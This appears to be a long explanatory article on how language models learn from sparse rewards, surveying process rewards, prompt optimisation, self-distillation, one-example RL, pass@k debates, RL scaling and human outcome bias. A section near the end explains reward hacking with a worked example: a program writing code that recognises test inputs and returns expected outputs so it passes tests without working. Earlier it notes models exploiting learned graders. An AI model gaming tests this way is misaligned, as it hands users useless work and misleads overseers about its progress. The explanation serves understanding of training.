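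With this arrangement, the program needs much less information from match results, because they only have to identify a good reward scheme, which is a short list of numbers. The rewards during the game provide most of the information needed to set the network's millions of parameters. By the earlier count, picking one scheme out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, but the program would need more than ten matches because the results are noisy.

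Max Jaderberg and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2019. After about 450,000 games, the agents won more often than strong human players in a tournament with 40 people, on maps that neither side had seen. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents had faster reactions and better aim, but they kept their lead when the researchers reduced both to human levels. The tournament showed that the whole system worked, but it didn't measure how much of that success came from selecting the rewards.

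The same two levels can exist inside one network. Branwen describes a network with memory in a T-maze where the food occasionally moves to the other arm. Training over many runs is slow, but it can produce a simple rule, such as "switch arms after a few failures". The trained network then adapts to each move of the food within a few attempts, without further changes to its parameters.

The slow test corrects only mistakes that lead to losses, and it works only if copies of winners can replace losers. Companies copy one another poorly, so bankruptcy mostly removes bad ones and keeps the rest from drifting too far. Branwen also notes that a corporation as large as Sears may take decades to fail.

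### Scores for each step of reasoning

A *process reward* is a score given to individual steps of a run, not only to its result. Mathematical solutions suit this kind of feedback because a teacher can mark each line.

The best-known early study is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a model had written. The researchers trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities. A solution with 20 steps at 99% each scores 82%, but if one of those steps is at 10% instead, the score falls to 8%.

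They then had the first model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and picked the one with the highest score for each problem. This gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when the grader had learned only from final answers and 69.6% when they picked the most common answer. The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, but process labels also gave better results in smaller experiments that corrected for this. The study used the scores to choose among finished solutions and did not test how well they would work as rewards in training.

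DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps when developing its reasoning model R1, but reported in 2025 that it had given up. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Judging whether a step is correct is hard too, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive in large numbers. And when a learned grader supplies the reward, the model learns to score higher without reasoning better, so the developers have to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek still considered such graders useful for ranking answers, but thought they improved large-scale training too little to justify the extra computing.

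Other researchers have since looked for cheaper ways to get labels, such as replays like those in VinePPO. Zhenru Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba found in 2025 that graders trained on replay results did worse than graders trained on judgements by people or another language model. One reason is that a model can make a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Ganqu Cui and colleagues used a grader that needs no labels for steps. The grader is a language model that learns only from final outcomes. It scores each token by how much more likely it makes that token than an unchanged copy of itself does. It also keeps learning from new outcomes during training, which gives the model being trained less opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes. Training reached the same reward about 2.5 times as fast as with outcomes alone, and the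 final reward was 6.9% higher. Process rewards can therefore speed up training, at least on mathematics and code, where a program can keep checking the grader against real outcomes.

A score for every step still leaves out the reasons behind it. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's chocolate but wants many more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". Separate scores for the base, the filling and the top might show the baker which layer to improve, but not that it needs more cherries.

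### Turning comments into better instructions

Programs often produce such comments already, for example an error message for a division by zero on line 73. A language model can read the message, so researchers have looked for ways to have the model learn from it.

The simplest way is to leave the model's parameters alone and rewrite its prompt, the written instructions it receives. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this for systems in which a language model plays several roles, such as writing a search query and then summarising what the search found. Each round has four steps:

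1. The program picks a set of prompts from a pool and runs the system on a few training tasks.
2. It collects the record of each run, including the model's reasoning, any error messages and the score.
3. It shows the record for one role to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites that role's prompt.
4. It runs the same tasks again and adds the new version to the pool if the average score improves.

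The written record helps with structural credit because it shows which role caused a failure. In one system, the second search query often repeated the original question. The original prompt had only asked for a query, while the rewritten prompt explained that the second search should look for whatever the first had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

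Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on a model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. MIPROv2, an earlier method, searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples.

| Task | Before | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
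| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private information (PUPA) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer runs. It used most of its runs only to score candidate prompts, and reached its best results after learning from between 79 and 737 training runs. But written feedback may not explain the whole difference. MIPROv2 also beat GRPO, by 12 points on HotpotQA and by nearly 9 on HoVer, so on those tasks improving the prompt by either method seems to help more than training the parameters. GRPO won on competition mathematics, where a few sentences of advice probably help less than training.

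GEPA's results also depend on how it selects prompts to build on. It chooses from all the prompts that have the best score on at least one task, which keeps unusual but promising prompts in the pool. Across four of the tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always built on the prompt with the best average. Combining roles from different lines of prompts improved one model's results slightly and made another's worse.

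*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) tests more directly what comments add. Its program improves a piece of text, such as a prompt or the written formula of a molecule. A language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator says whether it is better than the current one and why. The program keeps the better version, adds the evaluator's comment to a list, and shows the model the whole list before its next proposal.

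In one experiment, the program searched for molecules that a computer simulation predicted would bind to a given protein and resemble usable drugs. One candidate scored poorly because it lacked a basic amine, a chemical group that helps such molecules attach to that protein. A chemist or a language model can act on that explanation at once, but could not tell from the score alone that an amine was missing.

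| Feedback to the language model | Average score on six proteins |
|---|---|
| Full comments | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None, keeping the best of many independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Comments from the wrong molecules | 7.81 |

One bit per comparison was hardly better than no feedback at all. With full comments, the program scored higher than every other method tested and needed 3.8 times fewer simulations than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. The comments drew on chemical properties the evaluator measured and similar compounds it found in databases, so the experiment measures the value of that extra information as well as of a verdict in words. Individual scores also varied a good deal. On one protein, the program did better with half its comments shuffled than with a quarter shuffled.

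Lee and colleagues report that their method beats GRPO on prompts as well, but they took the GRPO figures from Agrawal and colleagues, so this isn't a second independent comparison. They also note that the method needs a good evaluator, which some fields lack.

### Turning comments into parameter updates

Instructions can't capture everything a model can learn from practice, and the model has to reread them on every run. Several methods from 2026 therefore use comments to update the model's parameters. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a model attempt a task, read a critique and try again. It then trains the model to give the improved answer on its first attempt.

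Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a second attempt. In their example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The program shows the model the question, the feedback and its own answer, and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token. Most tokens are about as likely as before, but the ones that caused n to be included are much less likely. The advantage of each token is

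Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | question, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1. Its advantage is the natural logarithm of 1/8, about −2.1, while a token whose probability doesn't change gets an advantage of zero. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same negative advantage. The program makes the same calculation for other tokens the model could have written at each point, so the model also learns what to write instead. This adds little computing time because the model only rereads its answer.

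On recent competitive programming problems, with error messages as feedback, a model with 8 billion parameters trained with the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. On problems so hard that the original model rarely solved them even in 64 attempts, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as simply trying again. Unlike GRPO, it can learn from error messages before any attempt succeeds.

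Hübotter and colleagues also tested the method without written feedback, on science questions and software tool use. When at least one attempt at a question passed, the model read that attempt before rereading its failures. Both this method and GRPO learned from pass-or-fail results alone, so any advantage had to come from using those results better. After five hours of training, the method averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. But one of the ten comparisons, a chemistry test with one of the two models, accounts for about 70% of that lead. GRPO was ahead in three of the ten, including both biology tests.

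*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses even less information. It tells the model only whether its answer was right or wrong, then has it reread the answer with that verdict in mind. For wrong answers, the resulting scores concentrate on a few tokens near the mistake. The outcome still supplies only one bit. The model picks out those tokens using its own knowledge of what mistakes look like, so a model that knew nothing about the subject would have no basis for choosing them.

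These methods bring back a form of temporal credit assignment. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) argues that scoring each token by how far the two sets of probabilities differ may ignore the token's effect on later ones. An early choice of method can look reasonable and still make the rest of a solution much harder. The paper instead treats the model that is given the feedback as an expert that the learner consults about situations the learner reached on its own, and proposes an update that accounts for the whole sequence.

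### The repeat entrepreneur

Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay compared the information in different kinds of training, gives the example of an entrepreneur who starts another company. People say she has hard-won wisdom, but very little of it comes from the one bit of information about whether her previous company succeeded. Over several years, she saw which advertisements brought in customers, how long suppliers took to deliver, and what happened when she hired in a hurry. She could learn from all of this before she knew how the company would end, and most of it would have been true however the company ended.

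Her conclusions about why a company failed are less reliable than what she saw directly, such as which customers paid late. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* cites research that people become experts when they have repeated practice, quick feedback on objective outcomes and an environment that doesn't change. Founding companies meets few of these conditions. She may blame the lease for a bankruptcy that the recession would have caused anyway, and then turn down a good location for her second shop.

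## Why language models can learn from pass-or-fail rewards

The repeat entrepreneur learns mostly from what she observes and very little from how her company ends. A language model in pass-or-fail training has little besides the outcome to learn from. It may write tens of thousands of tokens to solve a maths problem, or hundreds of thousands to complete a longer task, and then receive only a pass or a fail. Yet its test scores often rise sharply within a few dozen training steps, even though by the earlier counts it should improve very slowly.

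Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They start with a pretrained model and a set of problems that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and a policy gradient method such as GRPO adjusts the model according to the results.

### One problem and two million attempts

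In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single problem. In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail depends on the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the task is to find the speed that produces a certain pressure. The listed answer is 12.8.

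At each step of training, the model attempted this problem 1,024 times and the program updated the parameters eight times. Wang and colleagues tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems.

| Step | Attempts so far | Updates so far | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.0% |
| 20 | 20,480 | 160 | 53.8% |
| 60 | 61,440 | 480 | 69.8% |
| 500 | 512,000 | 4,000 | 70.4% |
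| 1,300 | 1.3 million | 10,400 | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 1.9 million | 14,880 | 74.0% |

Almost 90% of the gain came in the first 60 steps. Training on 1,209 problems instead of one raised the score only slightly, to 75.2%.

The model can't have learned much mathematics from the outcomes, because they all reveal the same thing, whether the answer key is 12.8. The untrained model gave that answer in 6.3% of 128 attempts, so learning that it is marked correct provides −log₂ 0.063, or about 4 bits, of information. Further outcomes add almost no information, and the model was passing nearly every time before step 100. The key is also inaccurate, since the true answer is the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.7 to one decimal place, and the untrained model already gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts.

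Wang and colleagues chose this problem using results from training on all 1,209, so the choice itself may have contained useful information. But they also tried 13 other problems one at a time, and 12 of the 14 raised accuracy by at least 28 percentage points. The model almost never passed the other two, because one had a wrong answer in the key and the other was too hard.

### What the model already knew

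The most natural explanation is that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the later training only had to get the model to use it. Three of Wang and colleagues' other experiments support this.

In one experiment, the model received a reward for any answer in the required format, right or wrong. Its accuracy still rose to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% in the matching experiment that rewarded the right answer. Another experiment removed the reward and kept only an entropy bonus, a common addition to training that encourages a model to vary its output. The model scored 63.4% after 20 steps, but continuing for long reduced its output to nonsense. In the third experiment, a larger model with 7 billion parameters was given the sail problem as an example in its prompt, with no training. Its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training that model on the problem brought its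 accuracy to 79.2%.

Most of the improvement therefore needed no information about whether answers were correct. Still, rewarding correct answers beat rewarding the format by 7 points on MATH500 and by about 6 points on average across six tests. The model also learned more than where to write its answer. When a second model marked the untrained model's work without regard to format, the score was 35.8%, almost the same as its original score, so the wrong format had been hiding few correct answers.

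Other models gained much less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved its average over the six tests by only 1.5 points after training on one problem and 2.3 points after training on 1,209, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 17 and 18 points. Training on a single problem seems to work this well only when a model has a lot of ability that it isn't yet using.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured how small a change to the model can be. They left all of a model's 7.6 billion parameters fixed and added a correction to each matrix W:

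W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions in which W already acts, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂, …, which many weight matrices can share. Training 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The training produced 90,000 outcomes, but the 13 numbers can store only 208 bits.

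The size of that gain is uncertain because the same paper also gives a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another team's tests. A second experiment, with harder training problems, provides better evidence. The average score across six sets of maths problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from training them all.

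A change this small can matter only because it builds on what the model has already learned. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the necessary knowledge and that training only needed to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They add that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and they hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters. All of these results are for mathematics.

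### Few bits about the right thing

Another explanation is that a pass-or-fail outcome measures success at the task, while next-word prediction mostly measures other things. Suppose a model can use two methods for a type of problem and only one of them works. If a textbook solution is 200 tokens long and each token carries one bit, perhaps only one of the 200 bits is about which method to use. The rest are about the author's wording, notation and order of presentation. Next-word training doesn't separate the useful bit from the others, so the model trains on all of them. A pass-or-fail outcome carries at most one bit, but wording affects that bit only if it changes the result.

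The experiment with 13 parameters supports this. Training the same 13 parameters on written solutions brought the model to 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. Imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues reason that when a model attempts a problem many times, whatever helps it pass is reinforced consistently, while the effects of everything else cancel out. A model that imitates written solutions also has to learn the author's style, which quickly uses up the capacity of so few parameters.

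A weakness of that comparison is that the source of the text differed as well as the kind of feedback. The written solutions came from other authors, while in reinforcement learning the model worked from its own attempts. Morris and colleagues point out that imitation might work differently if the model imitated its own output.

When the reward is 1 or 0, a single update that trains a model to imitate its own fresh successes is exactly a policy gradient update with a baseline of zero. Imitation provides a target for every token, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the attempt passed.

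However, relevance to the goal can't be the whole explanation. In Karpathy's Pong experiment, the outcomes were only about winning, but the network started with random parameters and still needed about 200,000 games to become slightly better than a simple opponent. The relevance of the bits can explain why reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model more efficiently than imitation does, but only pretraining can explain why so few bits are enough.

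### New abilities or more frequent ones

If pretraining supplies the abilities, pass-or-fail training may only make a model use them more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all the problems. For a single problem with pass rate p, this is

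pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise a model's average pass rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve when given many attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B, so its average pass rate has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

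Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from several families, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

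They also found that the untrained model could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The untrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Six different reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the untrained model at every number of attempts.

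The loss of rare solutions fits the trap Williams described in 1992, in which a policy stops trying an option and so can no longer learn about it. Yue and colleagues recovered only part of the loss when they made the trained models' output more random again.

For most users, the gain in pass@1 matters more than the loss. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. The finding is mainly important for understanding how far this kind of training can go.

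In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached through faulty reasoning, and that an untrained model will produce many of these in hundreds of attempts. They counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a second model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its untrained version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

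They also prove that rewarding only the answer favours correct reasoning on average, as long as correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to the right answer. Suppose a fifth of the attempts contain correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. The overall pass rate is then 42%, so the pass rate for attempts with correct reasoning is 48 points above average and the rate for the others is 12 points below. The proof assumes that the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it doesn't show that training can produce reasoning the model never had.

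Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, the untrained model had at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Neither paper's check is conclusive for mathematics, because Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems in total, and Wen and colleagues relied on a judge model with just 8 billion parameters, though they confirmed a sample of its verdicts by hand. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a faulty program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

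Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 as well as pass@1. In each of three rounds, they found problems that their model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary pass-or-fail training lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a model can get past its starting limits with very little help, but that help came from the teacher's solutions, so the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' view of what training on outcomes alone can achieve.

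A new ability is also harder to distinguish from a more frequent one than the dispute suggests. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the task about once in a billion attempts, so no practical test would show that it could. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the whole task 21% of the time. It could already do each step, but in practice it has gained the ability to complete the task. Yue and colleagues tested mostly single problems rather than long sequences of actions, and they left open whether more training, or training with many turns of interaction with an environment, would give a different result.

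### Why the starting pass rate matters

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem that it always fails, but a low pass rate also slows learning when some attempts do succeed, as a simple case shows. Suppose a model passes only when it chooses the right approach, and a single parameter θ controls the probability p of choosing it:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶿ)

With a learning rate of 1, Williams's rule changes θ by p(1 − p) on average. If a teacher shows the model the right approach instead, θ changes by 1 − p. An update from a demonstration is therefore 1/p times as large as an average update from an outcome. The table gives the number of average updates needed to raise p to 50%.

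| Starting pass rate | Updates from pass-or-fail outcomes | Updates from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 14 | 3 |
| 1% | about 110 | 6 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8 |

If the starting pass rate is ten times lower, training requires about ten times as many outcomes, but only two or three more demonstrations. GRPO reduces this increase in outcomes by giving rare successes higher scores, but only in groups that contain a success.

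This is why many developers add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and pass-or-fail training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from text that resembles its later tasks, such as worked solutions or records of programs using software tools. Ordinary web pages contain few examples of someone working through a long task, checking the results and correcting mistakes. Mid-training supplies these examples while the model's pass rate is still too low for outcomes to be useful. Pass-or-fail training then also has to change the model less.

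The order of the tasks matters for the same reason. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed for its first success. Problems it solved right away were easy, those that took 33 to 256 attempts were on the frontier, and those it never solved in 256 attempts were beyond it. If most of the problems were beyond the model, they mixed in easier ones so that enough groups contained both passes and failures. As the model improved, they dropped the easy problems. They sorted the problems again before each round because the model's abilities had changed.

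In self-play, a game's difficulty adjusts largely automatically to the learner's skill. When a program plays a copy of itself, each side wins about half of the decisive games, so each result provides close to one bit of information. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps the pass rate near 50% throughout training. This helped programs such as AlphaZero learn without pretraining. Maths problems don't get harder as a model improves, so developers have to find harder ones.

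### When a run lasts hours

Longer tasks usually have lower pass rates. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake fails the task, it completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training on shorter tasks can therefore prepare a model for longer ones if the longer ones consist of similar steps.

Each outcome also takes longer to arrive. If a maths solution takes five minutes to write, 1,000 rounds of attempts take three and a half days. If each attempt is a five-hour software project, 1,000 rounds take almost seven months. More processors allow more attempts per round, but they don't shorten each attempt. A developer can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but some outcomes then come from an older version of the policy, which makes the updates less accurate.

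In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord argued that the returns to this kind of training are poor. He used OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, which plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against computing on a logarithmic scale. Letting o1 use 100 times as much computing to answer raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. The chart for o3 roughly agrees, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% for a 10,000-fold increase.

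Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier research had estimated that using 1,000 times as much computing to answer questions improves a model about as much as using 100 times as much to train it, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answering questions does, the same improvement would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

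The early gains took little extra compute because developers had used so little for reinforcement learning before. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to a company chart. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the cost became too high. He also thought much of the benefit came from longer answers. In one example, training let a model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which helped more than the improvement at a fixed length.

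The small number of bits per run doesn't explain these poor returns by itself. If every bit from an outcome took 10,000 times as much computing as a bit from pretraining, the curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right, but its slope wouldn't change. The slope falls only if each new bit takes more computing than the one before, which happens when runs get longer during training. For example, if the length of a run grows in proportion to the number of runs so far, total computing grows with the square of that number. A hundred times as much computing then allows only ten times as many runs.

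Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research organisation that studies AI trends, agrees that the gains come largely with longer answers. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the computing axis. Ord had found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which partly answers this objection. He also compared o3 with GPT-5 on software tasks and science questions, and the results fit his estimate if GPT-5 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. But the charts that track accuracy during training cover only AIME, and all his evidence on the returns to more training comes from OpenAI.

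Epoch AI also argues that the slope isn't fixed. In one study, a better training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make its first attempts efficient because they were a small part of the total cost. Developers have probably improved their methods and training tasks since then.

The two sides also disagree about how long the cost of longer answers will last. Ord expects it to last because a company pays for training once but pays for answers every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of difficult maths problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions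 that smaller, cheaper models tend to do better on such tests than in ordinary use.

The reply adds that reinforcement learning has made some long tasks possible that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of computing. Its example is tasks from METR, which tests AI agents on work that it has timed skilled people doing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest that its tasks can measure reliably. Developers also changed their pretraining, mid-training and the software around their models over the same period, so these figures don't show how much of the progress came from pass-or-fail rewards.

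## Success for the wrong reasons

A run can pass a test in a way the test's designer did not intend. A firm, for example, can stay in business for years because customers like its products or because it hides its debts from its lenders. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a learner that receives only the outcome gives honest management and fraud the same credit.

Most of the credit errors described so far are random and average out over many games, as when a good return is blamed because the Pong player lost the point. Crediting fraud for a firm's survival is a systematic error. If fraud does help firms survive, each further run adds to the evidence in its favour. The learner has correctly identified what leads to a pass, and its only mistake is to treat a pass as proof of good management.

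### A shortcut that passes more often

Suppose a program writes software, and each attempt passes or fails a set of tests. Sound work passes only 90% of the time, because even careful programmers overlook things. A shortcut, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, passes 95% of the time but is useless to anyone who needs the software.

At first, the program takes the shortcut in 1% of its attempts. In each round of training, it copies attempts at random from those that passed, so the ratio of shortcuts to sound work grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056.

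| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 13% | 90.7% |
| 85 | 50% | 92.5% |
| 150 | 97% | 94.9% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 95.0% |

Anyone watching the pass rate would see steady improvement, while the share of attempts that produce useful software falls from 89% to almost nothing.

Collecting more outcomes makes the learner more likely to prefer the shortcut. If it compares 100 attempts of each kind, there is roughly a 7% chance that sound work happens to pass more often and the learner prefers sound work by luck. With 1,000 attempts of each kind, that chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. A single pass is also weak evidence of how the program achieved it. If half of all attempts use the shortcut, seeing one pass raises the probability that the attempt used it only from 50% to 51.4%.

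Policy gradients have the same weakness. The previous section described a proof by Wen and colleagues that rewarding right answers favours correct reasoning. For a large group of attempts, the average GRPO scores are

sound attempts: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

unsound attempts: −c(α − β) / σ

where c is the share of attempts that are sound, α and β are the pass rates of sound and unsound attempts, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. The proof assumes that α is greater than β. With α = 0.90 and β = 0.95, both signs reverse. When 1% of attempts use the shortcut, each shortcut scores +0.17 on average and each sound attempt scores slightly below zero. If the two pass rates are equal, training doesn't favour either kind.

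Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning that happens to produce right answers. They also apply the formula to length. If long attempts pass more often than short ones, training favours long attempts, which may be why models write at length even on simple problems.

### Judging a decision by its result

People also let results influence their judgement of decisions even when the results add no new information. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes an experiment in which 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The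 students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Each student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in a list of 15 cases. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful decisions 0.70 points higher on average. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

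The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to +30, people rated choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. They also rated taking the certain $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

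In a further experiment, the person who lost had made the better decision. Students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had unknown proportions. The classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the even one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. But of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

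Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was 0.64, although that figure is less certain because the group was smaller.

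### What a judge needs to know

Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes can sometimes be evidence about decisions. If a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. People can also learn from outcomes about risks they will face again. In the operation case, however, the students already had the relevant facts, including the 8% risk, so one death gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

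The usual advice is therefore to judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time. This requires a model of the situation. In the operation case, the model was the 8% figure, which someone had to get by counting deaths. The owners of the bankrupt firm have no such figure for the chance that a new shop in the city centre will fail, so they can't tell a reasonable risk from a foolish one.

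A model can also be wrong, and a judge who always trusts it will excuse bad decisions as bad luck. A single death is consistent with a risk of 8%. But if the risk were 8%, the chance that 20 or more of a hospital's next 100 patients would die is about 1 in 9,000. A hospital with that many deaths should doubt the figure, or ask whether its patients are sicker than those used to estimate it.

Outcome bias does most harm when the person judging a decision sees only one result. Over 1,000 similar operations, good and bad luck would largely cancel out, so a physician's record would be a fair guide to the quality of the physician's decisions. But a jury in a malpractice case usually hears about one operation. A board that dismisses a chief executive after one bad year can hardly separate the effects of the executive's decisions from luck.

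### Learning only from survivors

Counting many results doesn't help if the count leaves out failures. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argued that managers mostly learn from firms that still exist, and that risky practices can look beneficial among these firms even if they make no difference on average across all firms.

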